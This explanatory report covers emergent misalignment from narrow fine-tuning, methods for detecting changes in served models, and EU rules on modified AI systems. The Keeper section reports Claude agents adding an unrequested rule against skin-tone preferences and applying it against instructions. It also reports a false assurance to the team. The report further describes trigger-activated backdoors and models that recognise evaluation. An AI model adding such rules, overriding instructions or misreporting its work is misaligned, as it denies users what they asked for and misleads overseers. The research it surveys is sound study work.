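The best-known evidence that a narrow fine-tuning job can change unrelated behaviour comes from a group outside OpenAI. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect that they first reported in February 2025 and named emergent misalignment. ("Misaligned" here means harmful, deceptive or hostile to people.)

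Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer consisted only of code that had a security flaw, with no comment or warning. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets every account on the computer alter the copy. On tasks held back for testing, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o rarely did.

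The researchers then gave the model eight prompts unrelated to programming. In three of these, they asked what it would do as ruler of the world, told it they were bored, and told it they had had enough of their husband. In one answer the model suggested a hitman for the husband, and in reply to another prompt it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers sampled many answers to each prompt, had GPT-4o score them for harm, and discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. With GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50 per cent, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

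Models trained on secure code for the same tasks did not behave this way. In another control, the researchers kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent matters, because in the original data the assistant slips a flaw into the work of someone who trusts it, while in the teaching data it does what the user asked.

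They also produced a variant that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. They don't report how often it misbehaved in the *Nature* article. A company that didn't know the trigger and tested this variant with ordinary questions could easily conclude that it was safe.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions the original team chose after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. The effect in GPT-4o still seems real, because Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it with their own tests, in which training on insecure code raised deception by 23.1 percentage points.

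### Why a narrow lesson might spread

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature is a direction in that activity, like the steering vectors described in the section on Claude Fable 5. They picked the 1,000 of 2.1 million features that had become most active after training on bad advice, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity.

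One feature had an especially strong effect. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the feature affects misaligned behaviour.

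Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from its initial training text. In their account, fine-tuning on flawed code strengthens the malicious characters, along with their other habits, because those characters make flawed code more likely.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that a helpful character writes 98 per cent of a model's answers and a malicious one writes the other 2 per cent. Asked for code, the helpful character includes a security flaw 5 per cent of the time and the malicious one 80 per cent. The malicious character's share of all the flawed answers is

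$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.8} \approx 0.25$$

The malicious character writes only 2 per cent of all answers but 25 per cent of the flawed ones, so training that favours flawed answers strengthens it. If its share of all answers rose to 25 per cent, it would also answer 25 per cent of the questions about husbands and boredom. In the teaching control, the helpful character includes flaws when asked, as often as the malicious character does, say 80 per cent of the time. The malicious character's share of the flawed answers is then still 2 per cent, so training does not strengthen it.

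Several results support the general idea, although a real model doesn't contain two neat characters. Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car repair, and also by reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, where the training signal was only a score. In one reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, the text before the answer sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

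This account is incomplete, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a persona-related part of one fine-tuned model's activity while it answered questions. Only about a third of the misalignment disappeared, so the rest must reach the output by other routes. Similar features in different models also do not prove that the models work the same way internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether the same components produce the effect in each model.

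Text in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines cases in which harmful examples in the input led to misaligned answers on other subjects. The effect depended strongly on whether the format encouraged the model to continue the behaviour, as sample answers do, or only gave it a document to read. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier experiments in which examples in the prompt produced misaligned answers at rates of 2 to 17 per cent for medical and security advice. Examples of insecure code never did, so training GPT-4o on six thousand examples evidently had an effect that putting a few in a prompt does not.

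### Whether more training can undo it

Wang and colleagues found the damage easy to repair. They took the GPT-4o variant trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 small steps, which used fewer than 200 examples, its misalignment rate had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent, although that model was still more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

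Other researchers doubt that such quick repairs are reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, alternately on good and bad financial advice. At first the model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, and then to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They used only one model, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but anyone who repeats that experiment should check the length of the answers.

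Retraining meant to repair a model can also leave a fault that the usual tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers like Python code, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41 per cent.

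The contrast was much larger when the training data mixed good and bad examples. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions and 22.3 per cent with the coding prompt. In another test, the data consisted of recipes, and the fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The resulting model gave harmless answers to a user who was bored on a road trip. When the question was about a fishing trip instead, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time.

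The teaching control also shows some misalignment under these tests. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question included similar language about preparing a class. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3 per cent. Going by the persona example above, neither model should have been affected, so apparent intent can't be the whole explanation.

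Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This technique, called inoculation, is meant to make the prompt account for the bad behaviour, so that training changes the model's ordinary character less. It can work under ordinary prompts, and Anthropic has used a version of it in its own reinforcement learning. But the GPT-4.1 models still misbehaved under some harmless-looking prompts. They did so especially often under one with instructions not to fear offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post. Those instructions closely resemble the passages xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025.

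The original GPT-4.1 did not give misaligned answers under that prompt. This doesn't show what was in Grok's weights, but it is another reason to doubt xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model.

### Models that don't show the effect

Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models on insecure code twice, with different random starting conditions, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times.

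Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried 13 kinds of training data on eight open models. They tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible worsening had taken place:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

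Here *r* is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model was deceptive in 60 per cent of test answers before training and 80 per cent after, Δ is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. The average Δ across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

These two extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters the researchers trained left parts of it untouched, so another training method might have affected it more. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

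Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. These findings may conflict less than they seem to. The largest model in the Domingues study has 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect from insecure code. Insecure code also scored 0.00 in the Domingues study on the original eight questions, averaged across the models, and most of the damage there came from other data, such as wrong advice.

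That zero was misleading too, because the models trained on insecure code had still become more discriminatory (Δ = 0.18). Across the study, pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour. A customer who tests a variant with one short list of questions can therefore miss substantial changes in its behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. They saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one without a significant rise in misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, that checkpoint had already learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model that early stopping would not work. The disagreement may come from the different models and training settings, but early stopping takes little effort and is worth trying.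 It can still fail, as an early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one under adversarial prompts.

### Harmless training data

A customer who fine-tunes a model on benign data can weaken its safety training, making it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Domingues and colleagues trace this finding to work by Qi and colleagues in 2023. The insurer's letters contain no examples of refusal, so training on them does nothing to preserve that behaviour and can weaken it by changing weights it depends on. In a later result cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, harmful responses increased by an average of 6.51 per cent after benign training in models of the standard design.

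This is a different fault from emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones. Models that they trained to accept harmful requests complied with them but did not show the same broad hostility.

Providers can screen uploaded examples, but they can't catch everything. A filter can reject instructions for violence and will rightly pass the insurer's letters, but it may also pass thousands of subtly wrong answers about car maintenance. Wang and colleagues warn that such data could get past safeguards designed to flag malicious examples. The provider therefore also has to test the trained variant, using both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training data.

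Outsiders might also influence a model by planting text that a developer later collects as training data. They would not need to use a fine-tuning service or download any weights. Research on such poisoning suggests that a small share of the data can be enough to influence the model.

### Which companies still offer it

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026. On 2 July OpenAI also excluded those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI doesn't give safety as a reason in this timetable.

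The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's main products. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer said that users could train only versions of GPT-4.1 on examples and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini, the smallest GPT-4.1 model and customers' fine-tuned versions of both for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

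Existing variants keep working until OpenAI retires the model they were trained from. The customer then loses the variant, because OpenAI holds the weights. The insurer would still have its 3,000 letters, but would need to train another model on them or turn them into a prompt. The forum customer asked whether this meant the money spent on training had been wasted.

Other large providers still offered fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement. Tessl, which sells tools for programming agents, listed Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. These are a vendor's claims, and they don't mean that customers can fine-tune the newest Gemini or Claude models.

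A customer that can no longer use a provider's service can switch to an open-weight model, which has no shutdown date. The customer then has to do its own safety testing, since no provider checks the training data or the fine-tuned model.

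## What users and researchers can tell from outside

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can check whether the weights file has changed. People who use a model through a company's service see only its answers. With enough answers, they can often tell that something has changed, but they have much more difficulty telling whether the company retrained the model or altered the software around it.

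### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known attempt to measure such changes from outside, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one task, each model was asked whether a number was prime and told to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

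These figures come from the revised version of the study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composite numbers (numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves). A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on this set. In June, GPT-4 nearly always gave the same answer, calling 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite. (Chen and colleagues print 99.7, but the two percentages they add, 49.9 and 48.8, total 98.7.) It was right about 99.8 per cent of the composites and 2.4 per cent of the primes.

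The first version of the study used only primes, so the June model seemed to have lost nearly all its ability. The same model would have looked almost perfect on a set with only composites.

The code test had a similar weakness. An answer passed only if it ran exactly as the model returned it, and both models made more formatting mistakes in June. If a model puts correct code between marks that tell a web page how to display it, the text won't run until someone deletes the marks. A programmer would do this routinely, but the test counted such answers as failures.

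Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), computer scientists at Princeton, raised these objections and found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. They thought its responses to certain prompts had changed, and that people needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

The revised test partly answers them, because a model can't score 84 per cent on a balanced set by always giving the same answer. It also shows that most of the loss came from the June model no longer reasoning in writing. The March model wrote out its reasoning, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June model did not follow the instruction to reason and answered in about four characters, enough for "[No]". Without that instruction, the March model scored only 59.6 per cent, so written reasoning had added about 24 of the 33 points that GPT-4 later lost. The ability may still have been there for anyone who found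 the right prompt, but a customer whose program relied on the old prompt got worse answers.

Nobody outside OpenAI could tell what the company had changed. New weights are the obvious explanation, because the two versions were separate snapshots that customers could call side by side, but a hidden instruction to be brief could also have produced one-word answers.

Anyone who measures drift also needs to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in the other. On another of the 2023 tasks, counting a rare kind of number, 67.6 per cent of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June, far more than such variation could explain.

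The drift studies that *A Calibrated Instrument* reviews are harder to judge because none of them states the smallest change it could have detected. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used the same model name both times, but OpenAI can switch that name to a newer version, so they may have tested different weights.

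### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the problem into a standard statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference, and collects several answers per prompt from each. For an open model such as Meta's Llama, the reference can be the published weights running on the tester's own computer. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model like Claude, so their reference has to be answers they saved from the service earlier.

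The test compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It averages this count for pairs within the reference set, pairs within the service's set, and mixed pairs with one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is

$$D = m_{\text{reference}} + m_{\text{service}} - 2\,m_{\text{mixed}}$$

where each *m* is one of those averages. If the sources are the same, mixed pairs match as often as the others and *D* is close to zero.

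The two-weight model gives one-word answers, which makes *D* easy to work out. The original model answers A with probability 0.73 at *h* = 1, so two of its answers match with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.6058. After one training step towards B, A's probability is 0.57, and two answers match with probability 0.5098. One answer from each version matches with probability 0.73 × 0.57 + 0.27 × 0.43 = 0.5322. So

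$$D = 0.6058 + 0.5098 - 2 \times 0.5322 = 0.0512$$

Chance also produces some distance between two sets of answers from the same model. To find out how much, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, compute *D*, and repeat this many times. If the real *D* is larger than 95 per cent of the random ones, the test reports a difference. About one test in 20 on an unchanged model will give a false alarm, so someone who runs the test every day should expect about 18 a year.

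Ten answers from each version would not be enough to tell the two apart here, because the original would answer A about seven times and the retrained model about six. With 250 answers from each, the expected counts of A are 183 and 143, a gap of 40, and chance typically changes that gap by only about 10.

Gao and colleagues also used 250 answers from each source, ten for each of 25 prompts. Each prompt asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, in one of five languages, for up to 50 tokens. The researchers altered several open models by compressing the weights or adding a watermark, which skews word choice so that the provider can recognise the text later. The test's median detection rate for these changes was 77.4 per cent. It detected the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits, much less often.

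The test also detected retraining. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama on 1,000 examples, and after only 42 training steps the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. As with the goblins and the insecure code, training on one subject had changed the answers on another. Replacing the whole model was even easier to detect. The test caught every swap except those between some members of the Llama family, which it caught only about three times in four.

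In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 services, offered by nine companies, that claimed to run one of four Llama models. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5 per cent error rate, the test would wrongly flag only one or two services if all 31 were faithful. Some services' answers differed more from the real model's than a completely different model's would have.

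### Why the test can't name the cause

A service can fail this test because of new weights, a bug in the serving code or compression of the model. Compression, also called quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. In the two-weight model, rounding the retrained weights of 1.63 and 1.37 to the nearest half turns both into 1.5. The model then gives A and B equally often, without any further training. The answers would also change if the serving code used a different temperature or had a fault like the one that made Anthropic's software drop the most likely token, or if the system prompt gained an extra line.

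Sometimes a tester can't tell from the answers whether the company retrained the model or changed a setting, no matter how many prompts they try. One training step towards B shrank the difference between the two weights from 1 to 0.27. If an engineer instead keeps the original weights and raises the temperature to 3.72, the software divides the original difference by 3.72, which also gives 0.27. The two versions therefore have the same probabilities for every input.

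The pattern of changes in a model's answers can give clues to the cause, because retraining rarely changes all the answers in the way that a single setting would. If only the answers about chemistry change, for example, a new temperature setting is an unlikely cause. But the company might have retrained the model on chemistry, added an instruction about it, or started sending chemistry questions to another model.

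A pass on this test is weaker evidence than a fail. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test to check shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It applied the test and a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers, to eight model configurations from three providers. The model one provider sold as GPT-5 differed detectably from the official model on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass doesn't certify that a provider is serving the right model, because the test covers only the prompts the tester tried.

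A fault that affects few requests is easy to miss. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, so 250 test answers would have included about two from the wrong servers.

### Retesting 50 published findings

Researchers face a related problem when they test one or two language models and then publish a claim about language models in general. In November 2026, Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford, who also worked on the 2023 drift study, reported retesting 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, ranging from small open ones to the largest and most capable. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had stopped holding or become much weaker.

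*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives examples of such claims, including that models invent references and that they can't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Queen and Zou found that the rate of invented references is now at or near zero for the most capable models.

The study is not peer reviewed, and it compares generations of models. A 2026 model can differ from a 2024 model in size, architecture, training data and software at once, so the result can't show what retraining does to a single deployed model. Some findings may also have faded because the original studies overstated them.

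A finding about one model may not hold for newer ones. Turner describes an April 2026 article in *PLOS One* which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, released in 2024. The result may well be right about GPT-4o, but it is weak evidence about the models students were using when the article came out.

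Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, recommend that researchers justify their choice of model, identify what could undermine their conclusions, and state what they did about it. A study of a closed model should include the exact version and the date of every test, since the researchers may never be able to repeat the study.

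### The sabotage claims of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude would try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the claim drew nearly 3 million views. Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse compared two image models built for his own project. The one built with Claude still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean pictures after 4,000.

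The comparison is striking, but it involves only one attempt with each assistant, and the second may have benefited from what he learned in the first. To separate Claude's contribution from luck, he could give both assistants the same written instructions and starting code, and have each build the model ten times.

The most detailed evidence came from Jake Kozloski, who runs Keeper, an AI matchmaking company. He asked Neon whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code, and Neon reported that it had. Asking the question this way makes a yes more likely. A fairer test would take code written by Claude, other models and human programmers, remove the names, have Neon list the faults in each sample, and only then check whose code had the most.

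Kozloski then published a timeline, which Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) sets out in detail:

- **15 October:** An engineer told Claude to test every preference that members had given about looks, including skin tone.
- **20 October:** Keeper's machine-learning lead said to keep each preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later one of its helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and left it out by default. Half an hour after that, another helper added skin tone.
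- **22 October:** Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later its review agent said that a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted them anyway.
- **19 November:** Claude drafted a message assuring the lead that the model used all the preferences. Its notes from eleven minutes later record that a seventh of the members it had sampled were left with no usable preferences about looks.
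- **20 November:** A different AI agent, working on a new task, applied the rule that "skin tone is protected".

Keeper estimates that about 6.5 per cent of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes.

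If the logs are genuine, they support a serious complaint. Claude's agents added a rule that contradicted their instructions, and Claude gave the team false reports about it. Keeper's members were worse off whatever the cause.

The logs are weaker evidence of an intention to do harm. The same rule discarded preferences about freckles, which were unrelated to ethnicity but not tracked by Keeper's model. This looks more like a clumsy filter than a plan. Claude also recorded the damage in its own notes. Outsiders have seen only part of the evidence, because Keeper's engineer selected the events, Neon summarised them, and Kozloski published four redacted exhibits. Kozloski offered to show independent researchers the evidence on a shared screen, but according to Mint, he had not released logs for his other claim, that Claude deliberately spoiled a model for estimating members' IQ.

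### Why the logs can't show what Anthropic trained

Written text is enough to explain how the rule spread. One helper wrote that ethnicity was protected, and other agents could then receive that sentence in their input. The rule could last a month this way without a change to any agent's weights.

It's less clear why the first helper wrote the rule. Claude may have learned to avoid using ethnicity when it was trained against discrimination, and may have applied this even though Keeper's members had stated the preferences themselves. A line in the agents' system prompt or a comment in Keeper's code could also have suggested the rule. Someone with the full inputs could test these explanations by running the 20 October task many times. They could remove the suspicious lines, replace "skin tone" with "hair colour", or give the same inputs to another model.

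Such tests might show that Claude Opus 5.5, which the faulty code change lists as a co-author, tends to add rules like this, but not where the tendency came from. Anthropic could have produced the same log by training Claude to sabotage work, to avoid discrimination, or to be careful.

Edwin Arbus, replying for Anthropic on X, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had issued no official statement by 28 November, although Arbus wrote as "we". Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during long tasks. He suggested asking Claude to review those rules and remove them.

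His explanation fits the Keeper logs well and doesn't require Anthropic to have had a motive for interfering with a dating service. But outsiders can't check his statement about training or the accusation. As Drew Breunig warned, Claude's apologies aren't evidence either.

Anthropic limits the ability of one current model, Fable 5.2, to do AI research. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Arbus confirmed this and said that the limit makes the model, released on 9 November, less capable but does not secretly spoil anyone's work. He added that models without this change to their training, including Opus 5.5, can also be overcautious. If so, the limit can't explain what happened at Keeper. It could explain some disappointing answers from Fable 5.2, but a researcher can't tell from one bad answer whether the limit or an ordinary mistake caused it.

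### Evidence that could settle the cause

To find out why a model's behaviour changed, outsiders need information that only the company can give them.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Whether two releases behave differently on the same prompts | Which part the company changed |
| A dated change log | What the company says it changed, and when | Changes that it left out or didn't know about |
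| Hashes of the weights | Whether two files contain identical weights | Whether the servers loaded those files, and what any difference does |
| Auditor access | Which part causes the difference | Whether customers receive the version that the auditor tested |

A change log is the easiest of these to provide. Anthropic put one at the front of its Fable 5 system card, and the entry for 11 June 2026 records the change to the hidden safeguard along with corrections to figures and spelling. A log of the deployed service would also have to cover prompts, default settings and serving code, because those caused most of the faults that Anthropic traced in 2025 and 2026.

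An auditor with access to the old and new versions of both the weights and the software can run all four combinations. Here are some invented rates at which an agent breaks an explicit instruction:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 5% | 20% |
| New weights | 6% | 22% |

The new software raises the rate by 15 or 16 points with either set of weights, while the new weights add only one or two, so retraining would be the wrong repair. If the rate were high only when the new software ran the new weights, the fault would come from the combination, and neither team would find it by testing its own change with the old version of the other part.

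Some organisations can already make part of this comparison. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If both versions add unwanted rules at the same rate, Fable's extra safeguards are probably not the cause.

If the weights are responsible for the problem, the auditor still has to find out which part of the training caused it. This requires records of the training data and reward signals and, ideally, a second model trained in the same way except for the suspected step. Training a second large model is expensive, but a smaller copy or a short extra training run might give a useful answer.

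Auditors also have to allow for models that behave differently when tested. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Of the recent Claude models, this one most often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

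METR, which measures what AI models can do, tested an early version of an Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the released version. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suggests that Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. The motive is his guess, but METR's results are for a model that customers never received. Anthropic disclosed the difference. If a company didn't disclose such a difference, an auditor could discover it by comparing the hash of the file it had tested with the hash of the file in service.

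## How the law classes a retrained model

Comparing hashes shows whether a weights file has changed, but this is little help to a regulator, because nearly every training run changes the file, whether or not users would notice a difference. Lawmakers have therefore had to choose other tests for when a changed model needs new checks or paperwork.

| Rule | What triggers new duties | Can a prompt or code change count? | Who has the duties | Status in late 2026 |
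|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Yes | Whoever makes the change | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Retraining by an outsider with over a third of the original computing power | Not by this test | The outsider | In force |
| US, medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, outside an authorised plan | Yes | The manufacturer | In force |
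| California, frontier models | Release of a "substantially modified" model | Unclear | The developer | In force |
| New York, frontier models | Much the same as California | Unclear | The developer | Applies from January 2027 |

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, and another for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The strictest rules for systems cover uses that the Act classes as high-risk, including recruitment, education and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and markets it under its own name, must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, training data and human oversight.

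If someone makes a "substantial modification" to an AI system after it has been assessed, the result counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that, under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the new assessment is needed even if the current user keeps using the modified system and nobody sells it on.

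The definition covers more than changes to the weights. *Recital 128*, the European Commission's official explanation of the rule, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the program to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Unless the original assessment already covered all these changes, they probably count as a substantial modification.

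Smaller changes are harder to classify. The HR department might regularly retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change how its results differ between demographic groups. It might also adjust the scoring in the vendor's settings screen, without changing any code or training data. A setting can matter as much as training. Suppose that 20 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women score above 70, while 10 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women score above 80. If HR raises the shortlist cut-off from 70 to 80, a woman's chance of being shortlisted falls from 90 per cent of a man's to 70 per cent, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

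If the retailer makes a change like this and it is substantial, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system and has to get it assessed. If the vendor makes the change, for instance by replacing the program's language model with a newer one, the duty stays with the vendor.

A company can also become a provider by putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company sends CVs to a general-purpose system with a prompt template and gets back a ranked shortlist. This makes it the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though it hasn't trained anything. The insurer from the section on fine-tuning would also become a provider if it used its letter-writing chatbot to price health insurance, another use on the Act's high-risk list. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its HR staff use a general assistant to summarise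 CVs and then rank the candidates themselves.

### Learning that the provider planned for

Changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start, and described them in the technical documentation.

For the recruitment program, the provider could state that it will retrain the model every month on new applications of the same kind. It could promise to release a new version only if accuracy stays above 85 per cent and women's chance of reaching the shortlist stays above 80 per cent of men's. A retrained model with 88 per cent accuracy would need no new assessment if women's chance was 90 per cent of men's, but it would be outside the plan if the figure was 70 per cent.

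Without such an exception, a company that retrained a high-risk system as often as Cursor retrains Composer would have to consider a new assessment several times a day. Whether this kind of retraining fits the exception is debatable, because the recital describes systems "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas Cursor's engineers run a training process. But the general definition also excludes changes foreseen in the original assessment, so planned retraining may be exempt either way.

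Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how much to include in the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but leaves room for later changes. A provider could, however, describe its future changes so broadly that almost anything fits. The limits in the risk assessment are supposed to prevent this, so how well the rule works depends on how well assessors enforce them.

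Planned changes can also cause problems in other products. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates the risk of surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's vendor retrains it within an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program now receives ratings that mean something slightly different from those it was tested on. It may work less well as a result, even though nobody has changed it and neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

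The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He recommends that the guidelines list typical changes to the model, to safeguards and to the surrounding system, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". This would make clear that editing a prompt can count as a substantial modification. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in predictable rules, supported or commented on the series that includes his paper, though he alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions.

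The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) both explain that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This rule gives the owner of an old recruitment program a reason not to redesign it, even where a redesign would make it fairer. The guidelines could also clarify whether retraining alone would be a significant change of design.

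### When a general-purpose model counts as someone else's

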